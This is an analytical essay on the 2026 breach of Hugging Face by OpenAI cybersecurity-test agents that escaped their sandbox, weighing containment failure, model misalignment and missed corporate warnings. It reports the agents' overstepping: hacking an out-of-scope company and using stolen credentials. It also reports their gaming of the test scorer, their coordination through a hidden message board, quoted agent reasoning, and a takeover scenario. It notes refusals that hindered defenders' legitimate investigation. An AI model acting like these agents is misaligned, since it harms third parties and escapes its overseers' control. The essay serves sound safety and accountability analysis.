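None of the three conditions concerns the network boundary. They help explain why agents looked for a way out, and OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned in the same sentence. By then the company had moved away from its July account. Its August summary discusses four patterns of misalignment first and treats missing safeguards as a further factor. Now mainly outside critics, such as Horatau, see the breach as essentially a security failure.

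### Barriers that fail separately

These critics propose defence in depth, a security practice much older than AI agents. Engineers build several barriers and assume that an attacker will eventually get through any one of them. Horatau gives the example of web browsers. Their designers expect a malicious page to escape its sandbox at some point, so they limit the damage it can then do. A related principle, zero trust, means checking each request even when it comes from inside the network.

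Several specialists told WIRED that OpenAI had neglected both principles. Alex Zenla of the cloud security company Edera said that even if OpenAI made one mistake, other protections should have stopped the agents. Doug Turner, who directs engineering for Google's Chrome browser, described stricter controls on Chrome's AI bug-finding services. They run in containers cut off from the internet, and staff tightly regulate outgoing traffic and watch for suspicious activity.

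A second barrier adds little protection if the same failure can defeat both. OpenAI's block on internet access and its separation between agents both depended on the repository. OpenAI accepts the principle in its technical report, where it writes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and asks for independent measures to prevent, detect and limit an attack.

In the new design, OpenAI runs high-risk code inside virtual machines and places separate network controls around each sandbox and around the cluster. It bars high-risk agents from reaching the internet through another service, except a restricted one that serves stored copies. It also tries to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network rules. These measures are meant to leave few or no routes out, even for agents that control an entire cluster. Detection needs similar protection, because on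 19 July agents had read credentials for the tool OpenAI uses to find intruders.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon, says in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that these barriers have to lie outside the agent's own reasoning, where it cannot override them, because a system that seeks a goal will take routes its makers never intended. An agent may ignore an instruction in its system prompt to stay off the internet, but a network rule does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

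Some people doubt that stronger containment will be enough. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that nobody could patch everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but wants people to prepare for a time when even the best practices fail. Defence in depth partly addresses the employee's concern because it does not require anyone to find every flaw. But the July agents were good at combining small weaknesses, and it is uncertain how many layers of defence would stop more capable agents.

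### Why the agents tried

The main objection to the containment view is that a weak boundary explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that attacking an outside company was plainly not an acceptable way to pass the test. A reader commenting on Newport's article calls the breach a textbook case of misalignment, in which a capable system, not necessarily a malicious one, pursues a narrow goal regardless of the damage.

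The August disclosures strengthened this objection. The agents already had a way to produce the correct flag, so the network did not force them to go on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most continued anyway.

The best reply is that developers test models because they do not know what the models will do, and containment exists for that reason. A sandbox that works only if the agent does not try to leave is of little use. Zenla treats all AI as untrusted and builds accordingly. Newport similarly argues that AI companies already knew their models could produce strange plans and should have restricted the models more carefully. On this view, the agents' motives matter for research, but OpenAI should have planned for bad motives.

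I find that persuasive as an account of OpenAI's responsibility to Hugging Face, and as advice for the next test.

Containment is less helpful once a model is deployed. Customers give agents internet access and passwords because the work requires them, so no sandbox can keep the agent away from everything it might misuse. Product safeguards can catch some of that misuse, but much still depends on what the agent is inclined to do.

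## The case that the models were misaligned

Nobody at OpenAI told an agent to attack Hugging Face, whose servers were not part of any agent's assignment. People who blame misalignment think this matters more than the holes in the sandbox. Within days of OpenAI's first statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the breach an alignment problem in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Mowshowitz argued that a stronger sandbox would not solve it and that OpenAI had to fix its training, which nobody yet knows how to do.

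Someone can hold this view and still fault the sandbox. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Mowshowitz also describes total failures of infrastructure and supervision, but calls the failure of alignment training "the failure that matters most".

The main evidence is what the agents chose to do after the boundary failed. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, yet about 1,200 of them cooperated. A leaky repository let agents contact one another but gave them no reason to help. The situation didn't force them to take part either, since OpenAI found some agents that read the message board, judged the activity wrong and refused.

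If a model tends to go around limits, each repair works only until the model finds the next gap, and more capable models find more gaps. OpenAI had a fresh repository running by 6 July, and agents were back on the internet two days later. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But OpenAI had left the repository's own internet connection in place, so the failure of this partial repair is weak evidence about how long a well-designed boundary would last.

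### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI hardly mentioned alignment in its July statement. Mowshowitz complained at the time that the company was treating the matter almost entirely as a security problem.

By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

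New evidence explains part of this change. OpenAI had searched its training and test records with monitors it had adjusted to detect the behaviour seen in July, and METR's investigators had studied the transcripts. OpenAI later learned how many agents had cooperated and that similar behaviour had appeared in training. But it already knew in July that its models had attacked another company to pass a test, and that alone fits the usual meaning of misalignment.

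### The four patterns

OpenAI's August summary names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the breach.

It treats reward hacking, specifically agents looking for solutions online, as a primary cause. OpenAI has found that models cheat in more complex ways as they become more capable. METR thinks most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. That would still be reward hacking, because they wanted to use that knowledge to deceive the scorer.

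OpenAI calls the second pattern persistence on seemingly impossible tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort. Many were also "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a test is marked in order to get the highest reward. This is why they kept trying to get past the nonexistent check.

Unauthorised communication often began when an agent found a note or file that another agent had left as a memory aid, and realised that the two could exchange messages. OpenAI trains agents to share work on the same task through an official tool, but in July agents with different tasks built their own channel.

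Agents also adopted one another's goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks and obtained access or information for the group. One held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission.

OpenAI wants its models to be persistent and collaborative, and customers will pay for both, so the company cannot simply train these traits away. It has to teach a model where to stop, which is harder to specify.

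OpenAI's plans reflect this. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the agent for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions even when they find an exposed password.

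Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, works on the risk of people losing control of AI. In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra argues that companies should remove the training tasks that reward hacking. Cotra considers it more fragile to keep those tasks and add penalties elsewhere, because this pushes the model towards both cheating and avoiding punishment. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed that OpenAI's technical report contained so little reflection on the company's approach to alignment.

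### Did the agents only want a good score?

The best objection is that the agents sought the score they had been trained to seek and meant no harm. There is good evidence that they meant no harm. In a summary of METR's findings, Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent gave a misleading description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Cotra told Patel that the agents barely thought about humans at all.

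Some critics conclude that talk of a rogue AI is misplaced. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* criticizes the "breathless headlines" that used the phrase. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, said in an exchange that Mowshowitz quoted that the best case would be that an unrestricted model had followed its instructions.

Mowshowitz answers that a model which does whatever it takes to satisfy its own reading of an instruction is a classic case of misalignment. He argues that someone who is told to make money and robs a bank cannot use the instruction as a defense. In his view, a well-aligned model would understand that the person who gave the instruction did not mean for it to attack a third party.

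The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He accepts several mitigating factors, including the nature of the test and the missing safeguards, but argues that an AI can be misaligned even when it is "only doing what it was told". His example is the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, in which an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips.

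This reply succeeds because misalignment does not require hostility. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whether or not the agents wished it harm.

The agents also seem to have cared about more than their own scores, though the evidence that they were strongly loyal to the group is thin. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Cotra regards this as one of the most worrying features of the breach, because the group's main projects depended on such volunteers. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one series of experiments backed out when it was due to run a riskier one itself. Patel suggests that the agents' willingness to help could come from training in which several of them shared a reward.

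Patel also asked why the agents cared about a test whose result would not change the model. Cotra replied that a model that tried only when it expected a reward would be useless to customers, and its developer would discard it. Companies therefore keep models that try hard in every setting. This makes the objection less reassuring. A model that has learned in training to pursue success too aggressively may do the same in paid work, although OpenAI's product safeguards seem to suppress much of that behaviour.

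Cotra thinks it would be silly to avoid the word "motive" here, although a related criticism is that people should not apply it to software at all. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which gives them concepts such as sacrifice, and reinforcement learning then makes them pursue goals inventively. The July agents had several theories about how the scorer worked, tested them and kept backup plans. Describing this as a motive helps predict what they will do next, without implying that they feel anything.

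### Does the breach foreshadow loss of control?

OpenAI, METR and most of the commentators in this section accept that the July agents were misaligned. Cotra and Mowshowitz also believe that the breach points towards loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI accepts a milder form of that view.

OpenAI's August summary twice calls the breach a "warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger while the damage is still limited. The first time, OpenAI says that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The second time, it says that current capabilities create the possibility of "loss-of-control incidents". Fortune (2026) had already used the phrase the day after OpenAI's first statement, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) followed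 on 27 July.

OpenAI's condition about safeguards leaves open the possibility that better safeguards would be enough. Mowshowitz expects safeguards to fail in the medium to long term, and thinks the models will keep getting worse in this respect unless OpenAI changes how it trains them.

Writing in a personal capacity in late August, Cotra said the breach felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra was judging how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not estimating a 50% chance of a takeover.

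In the interview with Patel, Cotra contrasts the July agents' behaviour with a typical reward hack a year earlier, which was a quick opportunistic act by one agent, such as editing the tests its program had to pass. The July agents worked together for five days on projects that might have needed weeks. They also improved their internet access and collected information because these might prove useful later. AI safety researchers have long predicted such behaviour, because more resources and more freedom to act usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. They call this idea instrumental convergence.

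Cotra worries most about a takeover that begins inside an AI company. In this scenario, agents gain enough access to run copies of themselves without any employee knowing, which Cotra calls a rogue deployment. The copies recruit newer models as the company finishes them, or corrupt their training data. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its research over to AI, until the hidden group effectively controls what the company builds. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment within about six months, by early 2027, unless security improved dramatically.

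The July agents did not get that far. Cotra says they lacked the permissions to launch more agents during the days METR studied, and worked within budgets that people had set. Patel thinks agents may already be closer than this suggests, and cites Hugging Face's finding that they had spread self-restarting programs across 11 machines. The agents did try to keep a foothold there, but on another company's computers and for the sake of a test. When agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, they acted so conspicuously that the company soon noticed.

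Cotra considers the agents' lack of interest in humans the most important mitigating factor, but a fragile one. Cotra thinks they would probably have put as much effort into deceiving people if they had read in the ExploitGym paper that people, not an automated judge, would check their work, as METR's staff do in their own tests. The same models can give relationship advice, which takes a good deal of knowledge about how people think.

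This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and nobody can now run the internal research model to find out. How likely the prediction seems therefore depends on how similar one thinks deceiving an automated judge is to deceiving a person who can become suspicious, ask questions and turn the computer off.

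Cotra also told Patel that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The public learned of the breach because careless agents attacked an outside company that noticed them. Agents that stayed inside their developer's systems and hid carefully could do more damage and leave less evidence. If so, the absence of another such incident would not be very reassuring.

Other commentators are less sure that the danger is close. Patel finds Cotra's scenario very concerning but doesn't expect AI to take over AI research in earnest until the 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. He leaves open how long it will be before an AI has both the ability and the motive to go rogue. Platformer names Cotra's account as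 one of two that prompted new discussion of whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to slow the development of the most advanced models.

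## The warnings OpenAI missed, and how the breach came to light

The third explanation for the breach is that OpenAI had enough warning to prevent it and did not act. In late May, more than six weeks before any agent ran code at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. A leaky sandbox and misaligned agents can't explain why the company was still running the test in July.

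OpenAI accepts much of this. In its August summary, it writes that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the breach. People still disagree about how much those weaknesses mattered and how much blame the company deserves.

### Four chances to stop

The first warning came at about the time agents got onto the internet through the package repository, on 26 May. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. In August, OpenAI did not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

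*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that OpenAI ignored this warning. That may be right, but the published facts are also consistent with a team reporting what it saw to someone who did not understand why it mattered.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders linked the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the repository as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the repository the evening before, but OpenAI does not say whether the responders noticed.

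The on-call staff's response is partly understandable, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and an alert about suspicious network activity is less surprising during one. OpenAI also argues that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. But the responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. They seem to have lacked a rule making this behaviour a reason to stop, and OpenAI has since promised to write one.

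On 5 July, after the repository had collapsed, another alert led responders to the agents' administrator accounts, and this time OpenAI opened a formal security incident. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which the on-call responders had identified eight days earlier.

The gap in their knowledge affected the repair, which was aimed at the flaw and not at the agents' cooperation. Fixing the flaw may be enough if isolated agents each stumbled on it, but if the agents are telling one another what they find, one agent's next discovery will soon be available to hundreds.

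OpenAI then restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a decision many security specialists find hard to understand. Jake Williams, an outside expert for the security company IANS, points out in its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI knew its agents had been exploiting the repository. He calls the failure to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again "nothing short of negligence".

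The events of the next two weeks support that criticism. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, but the company does not mention investigating the attempt. Agents retook administrator control on 13 July, and no alarm reached the company for six days.

### What an earlier decision would have changed

These four decisions did not matter equally. Stopping the run on 27 June would have stopped one group of agents. But the July agents worked in a fresh repository and escaped through a different flaw, and the agent that started the main July board did not know about the earlier board. Stopping the run would therefore have prevented the breach only if it had also led OpenAI to change its plans for the next test.

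OpenAI might have achieved more by acting in late May. If Willison is right that the research model's training began on 11 June, the company had about two weeks to close the first board and the route to the internet before training started. How much difference this would have made depends on how far the model learned its habits in training.

The restart on 7 July is the clearest case. If OpenAI had waited to restart until agents could no longer use the repository's internet connection, the agents could not have left by the route they took the next day, whatever they had learned in training. They might have found another way out later. But OpenAI did not need special insight into the models to decide to wait, because it had just discovered that agents controlled the one service connecting them to the outside world.

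### Warnings from employees

Two employees had also warned OpenAI's executives months before the breach, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails its reporters saw, the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, say OpenAI added no further protections.

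This is probably the most damaging evidence for the third explanation. The two employees had identified beforehand a gap that OpenAI admitted only afterwards, when it disclosed that its chain-of-thought monitors had not run on the July tests. But it is unclear which tests the executives had in mind. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the attack, though it was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol.

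The newspaper presents the emails as part of a pattern. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, independent researchers had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and OpenAI at first did not take their reports seriously. Employees said President Greg Brockman and Chief Information Security Officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions, and CEO Sam Altman was not closely involved. Saxe, who in July had called the testing itself normal, now said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure.

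Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported in November that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Complaints over so long a period make it less likely that the July breach was an isolated lapse, but general complaints about security are much weaker evidence than the two emails about monitoring tests.

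OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it had to improve its safety work faster.

### How Hugging Face caught the intruders

Hugging Face noticed the break-in without help from OpenAI. It uses a language model to sort through security signals, most of which are harmless, and in July several signals together pointed to an intruder. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face lists among its repairs a change that gets serious alerts to staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had not always reached staff that quickly.

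Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. It then used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. These agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and identified the real damage. Hugging Face says this took hours, while such work would usually take days.

The first models Hugging Face tried were commercial ones, and they were little use. The investigators had to submit many real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own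 machines, so it also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

Filters of this kind hindered the investigators, while OpenAI had switched them off for the agents under investigation. Hugging Face advises other companies to have ready, before an attack, a model they can run themselves, but says it does not oppose safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access.

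When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. According to Booth, it had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, including the local police.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

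On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, and its ExploitGym tests were still running. Hugging Face had described an autonomous system, apparently built on a tool for security research, that operated through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. That description fits OpenAI's tests well, though other organisations also run agents this way. Anyone who knew what the on-call staff had found on 27 June would have had a reason to check whether OpenAI's agents were involved.

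OpenAI's own investigation began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July with an alert about unusual use of the repository's permissions. More than five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the tests, and agents did much of the worst damage to OpenAI's research cluster in that time. OpenAI says it saw no sign that day of a connection to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored in the account at Organization 1, and they contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same Organization 1 account. These three matches made a coincidence very unlikely.

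The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the question of whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to a model it could run itself. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own cluster triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July, independently of Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate. Hugging Face might still have traced the break-in to OpenAI, because it had the server's name in its records.

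OpenAI told the public about the breach on 21 July, 56 days after agents first reached the internet through the repository and eight days after Hugging Face locked them out.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had stopped all work with the internal research model's family, and on 25 July the company halted the model's remaining training and use. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. Nguyen and colleagues end their "64-day sequence of operational failures" on this date.

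### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI and Hugging Face released the story in stages, and journalists later added to it.

| Date (2026) | Who published | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on OpenAI's models and came from a hacking test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline, including the agents' base in a Modal customer's container |
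| 28–29 July | OpenAI | The name of the repository software, the main model's status as a research prototype, and the use of four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat conference | The message boards, the escapes since May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR | The warnings of late May and 27 June, how many agents took part and why they attacked |
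| 29 September | The New York Times | The two employees' emails to executives |

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the suspicious activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the statement left out the observation in late May, the 27 June alert and the administrator-level compromise that OpenAI had found on 5 July. Readers could easily conclude that the company had caught its agents the first time they misbehaved. OpenAI did call its findings preliminary, and it published them within two days of the 19 July alert.

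The first accounts also seemed to conflict. The Record noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Later timelines reconciled the accounts by showing that agents had used exposed credentials to get onto the site and then uploaded the dataset.

The number of known flaws in the repository software also grew. OpenAI mentioned one on 21 July. A week later, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight in JFrog's release notes, which credited OpenAI with reporting them.

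Willison's detailed timeline of the Black Hat talk includes neither the late-May observation nor the June alert. OpenAI disclosed both on 26 August, 36 days after it admitted responsibility. The disclosures showed that some of its staff had watched the escape develop, whereas the earlier story was that it came as a surprise.

It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to disclose any of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the internal research model was never for sale. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the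 agents did.

### Hindsight and blame

OpenAI's main defence is that the warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. In its August technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It admits a mistake only in the shorter August summary, where it writes that they "should have". The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings, separately from the technical investigation.

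Brockman offered reporters a related explanation in July. According to Forlini, he said models are now capable in so many ways that one can lose track of any single ability. That might excuse underestimating how well the agents could attack Hugging Face, but it does not explain the restart, because by then OpenAI knew the agents had taken over its repository.

The warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, which is a reasonable defence of the on-call staff in June, who saw only a small part of what was happening and could not know where it would lead. That defence is much weaker for the decision of 7 July, and it does not apply to the employees' emails, which executives received before anything had gone wrong at Hugging Face.

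Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS expert, was glad that OpenAI had published the details but thought they made the company look worse, because they showed how many missing controls could have prevented the breach. She also faulted OpenAI for telling other companies to learn from the breach without explaining what they should do or funding a public working group to develop better practices.

Nguyen and colleagues go furthest, objecting to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because people at OpenAI set the goals and the limits. They see conventional failures of safety management, for which a company can be held legally responsible, and warn that investigators who begin with the models' behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They consider it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, although the firings alone do not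 establish the company's reasons.

They overstate parts of their case. They attach METR's count of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the June alert, but METR was counting activity on the July message board, which did not exist at the time of the alert. Calling the models misaligned also doesn't necessarily excuse OpenAI, because OpenAI trained them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames the company for poor security controls and for careless training that left the models inclined to act dangerously. He doesn't think other AI companies are much better.

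Their point about investigators matters in practice because several inquiries are under way. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states. Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, calls for new management and expects the employees' emails to feature in any lawsuit. In early August, before the missed warnings became public, Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Delangue, whose company was breached, said he strongly believed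 that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Where the three explanations part

The three explanations can all be true. OpenAI could have built a weak boundary, trained models that were inclined to cross it, and failed to act when they did. The disagreement is about which failure mattered most, and so what has to change.

How to explain the breach and prevent another depends largely on whether the agents recognized that they were out of bounds, and on what goal they were pursuing. If an agent mistook Hugging Face for part of its assignment, it would need clearer instructions and a stronger boundary. Misalignment would be a larger part of the explanation if the agent recognized that Hugging Face was off limits and went ahead anyway. It also matters whether the agents learned this behaviour in training or the unusual conditions of one test produced it, because behaviour learned in training could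 appear again in a much better test.

If the safeguards OpenAI already had would have stopped the agents in time, the decision to leave them off counts heavily against the company's management, even if the models were badly misaligned. If other companies had similar incidents, OpenAI's own mistakes would be a less complete explanation of the breach.

The third explanation is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because only OpenAI knows whom the internal team told in late May and who approved the restart on 7 July. By contrast, transcripts can show what an agent was thinking, and network records can show how it got out.

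## Did the agents know they were out of bounds, and what did they want?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they had no permission to do so, and said so in their reasoning before carrying on. Most seem to have gone there to find out how their test was marked. A smaller group was mainly looking for answers. The evidence comes chiefly from transcripts that METR and Redwood Research studied. It is strong on whether the agents knew they lacked permission. The account of their motives relies on a hurried classification by an AI model, although the agents' actions also support it.

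### What the agents wrote about their limits

OpenAI had told each agent to attack its target program only through the flaw named in the task, and had warned that any other approach would fail. Agents worked out without being told that other companies were off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another accepted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then gave its reasons for doing it anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

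Some agents were less sure. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", before adding, "Yet goal solution."

METR had an AI model search transcripts for remarks of this kind and found that agents often made them. METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Several agents described the systems or people involved as "real", so those agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for a mock-up built for the test.

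That search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, which METR drew at random from about 285. OpenAI had picked those 285 because they contained signs of the intrusion. The result is good evidence that agents in the attack commonly knew they were out of bounds, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the roughly 700 attackers knew.

The agents' written reasoning may also be incomplete, or include justifications that did not affect what they did. Compared with most remarks, an agent's admission that it lacked permission is less doubtful, because the agent gained nothing by writing it and had no obvious reason to if it believed the attack was allowed.

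METR found that the agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, usually because a check blocked their next step. But an agent in a hacking test expects to meet security checks, so this reasoning is weak evidence of whether it thought it was allowed to be there. Some agents stopped to ask for permission, which is stronger evidence.

Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds usually joined it anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. METR counted preparatory work, such as searching for exposed credentials, as taking part, so the figure includes some fairly minor contributions. It also found that agents' stated ethical concerns rarely limited what they did, although a few agents made small changes to their approach. One agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running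 machines. It decided that using the key this way would be too great an ethical risk, but kept exploring the company's systems with other stolen credentials.

### Asking the other agents for permission

OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused. It wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and noted that its instructions covered the assigned target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a hard deadline of six minutes. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

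Nothing relevant to the agent's objection had changed. The message came from another agent, which had no more authority than the first to approve an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agent forgot its qualms, and that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another.

The agent may have been confused about who could give it orders. METR notes that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, and the board used "GO" to release agents that were waiting on a "HOLD". An agent could have read that timing signal as permission. Or it may have been looking for an excuse. The few lines OpenAI has published aren't enough to tell.

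In the second episode, agents had access to email credentials through the container they had taken over at Modal. An agent that wanted a non-public dataset considered sending the dataset's owner one polite email that explained the research and asked for access. It had doubts about this too: "Direct emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering." (Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up access or information.) It posted the idea on the board and asked the team to consent or veto.

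Agent 38148c, which had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the dataset that first got past the company's protections, answered. It reasoned that the owner probably wouldn't want such a message and that sending it would be social engineering outside the sandbox. It vetoed the email and advised the other agent to seek the data only through Hugging Face. The other agent accepted this at once: "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

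OpenAI cites the exchange as a sign that some ethical boundaries could stay active while the group moved further from its task. That seems right, but it is odd that 38148c objected to emailing a stranger and not to breaking into the company that held the stranger's data. Not every agent observed the same limit. METR found another that used a stolen credential to request access to a dataset, choosing that credential because its account looked well established and so more likely to win approval.

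In both episodes, an agent with doubts let the other agents decide and followed their answer, which was yes in one case and no in the other.

### The agents that refused

A few agents stayed out of the attack. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." METR describes another that decided to avoid the activity after concluding that a fellow agent was probably behind a set of malicious datasets.

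Some agents went further than staying away and, according to OpenAI, at times took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI illustrates this with a message in which an agent declined to run code on Hugging Face's servers because doing so was off task and unethical. It does not explain what these agents destroyed or whether they stopped any transfers.

Neither investigation counts the refusals. More than 90% of the 533 agents joined, so at most 53 did not, and some of those may have been busy rather than refusing. METR mentions that a small fraction of agents on the board kept to their own tasks.

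No agent is known to have alerted a human to the hacking or cheating. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered doing so, and found between three and six. These agents had no obvious way to raise an alarm, and they did not look for one. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face and wondered whether it could notify someone, but saw no user to tell.

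One agent did call for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs, but it posted the call on the message board, whose readers were the agents doing the hacking. So an agent that refused to take part left the attack one participant short but didn't warn either company.

### The check that OpenAI had left out

When agents first got past Hugging Face's protections on 11 July, agents on the board had known for about two days how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

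The agents expected the scorer to check more than whether they had captured the flag. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and the benchmark's public code, which both require an agent to capture the flag by using the assigned flaw. OpenAI's own instructions also said that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents' belief was therefore reasonable, and it was correct for the published benchmark, but OpenAI ran its own version of the scorer, which checked only the flag. OpenAI calls the agents' effort a "failed metagame" because none of it could improve their scores.

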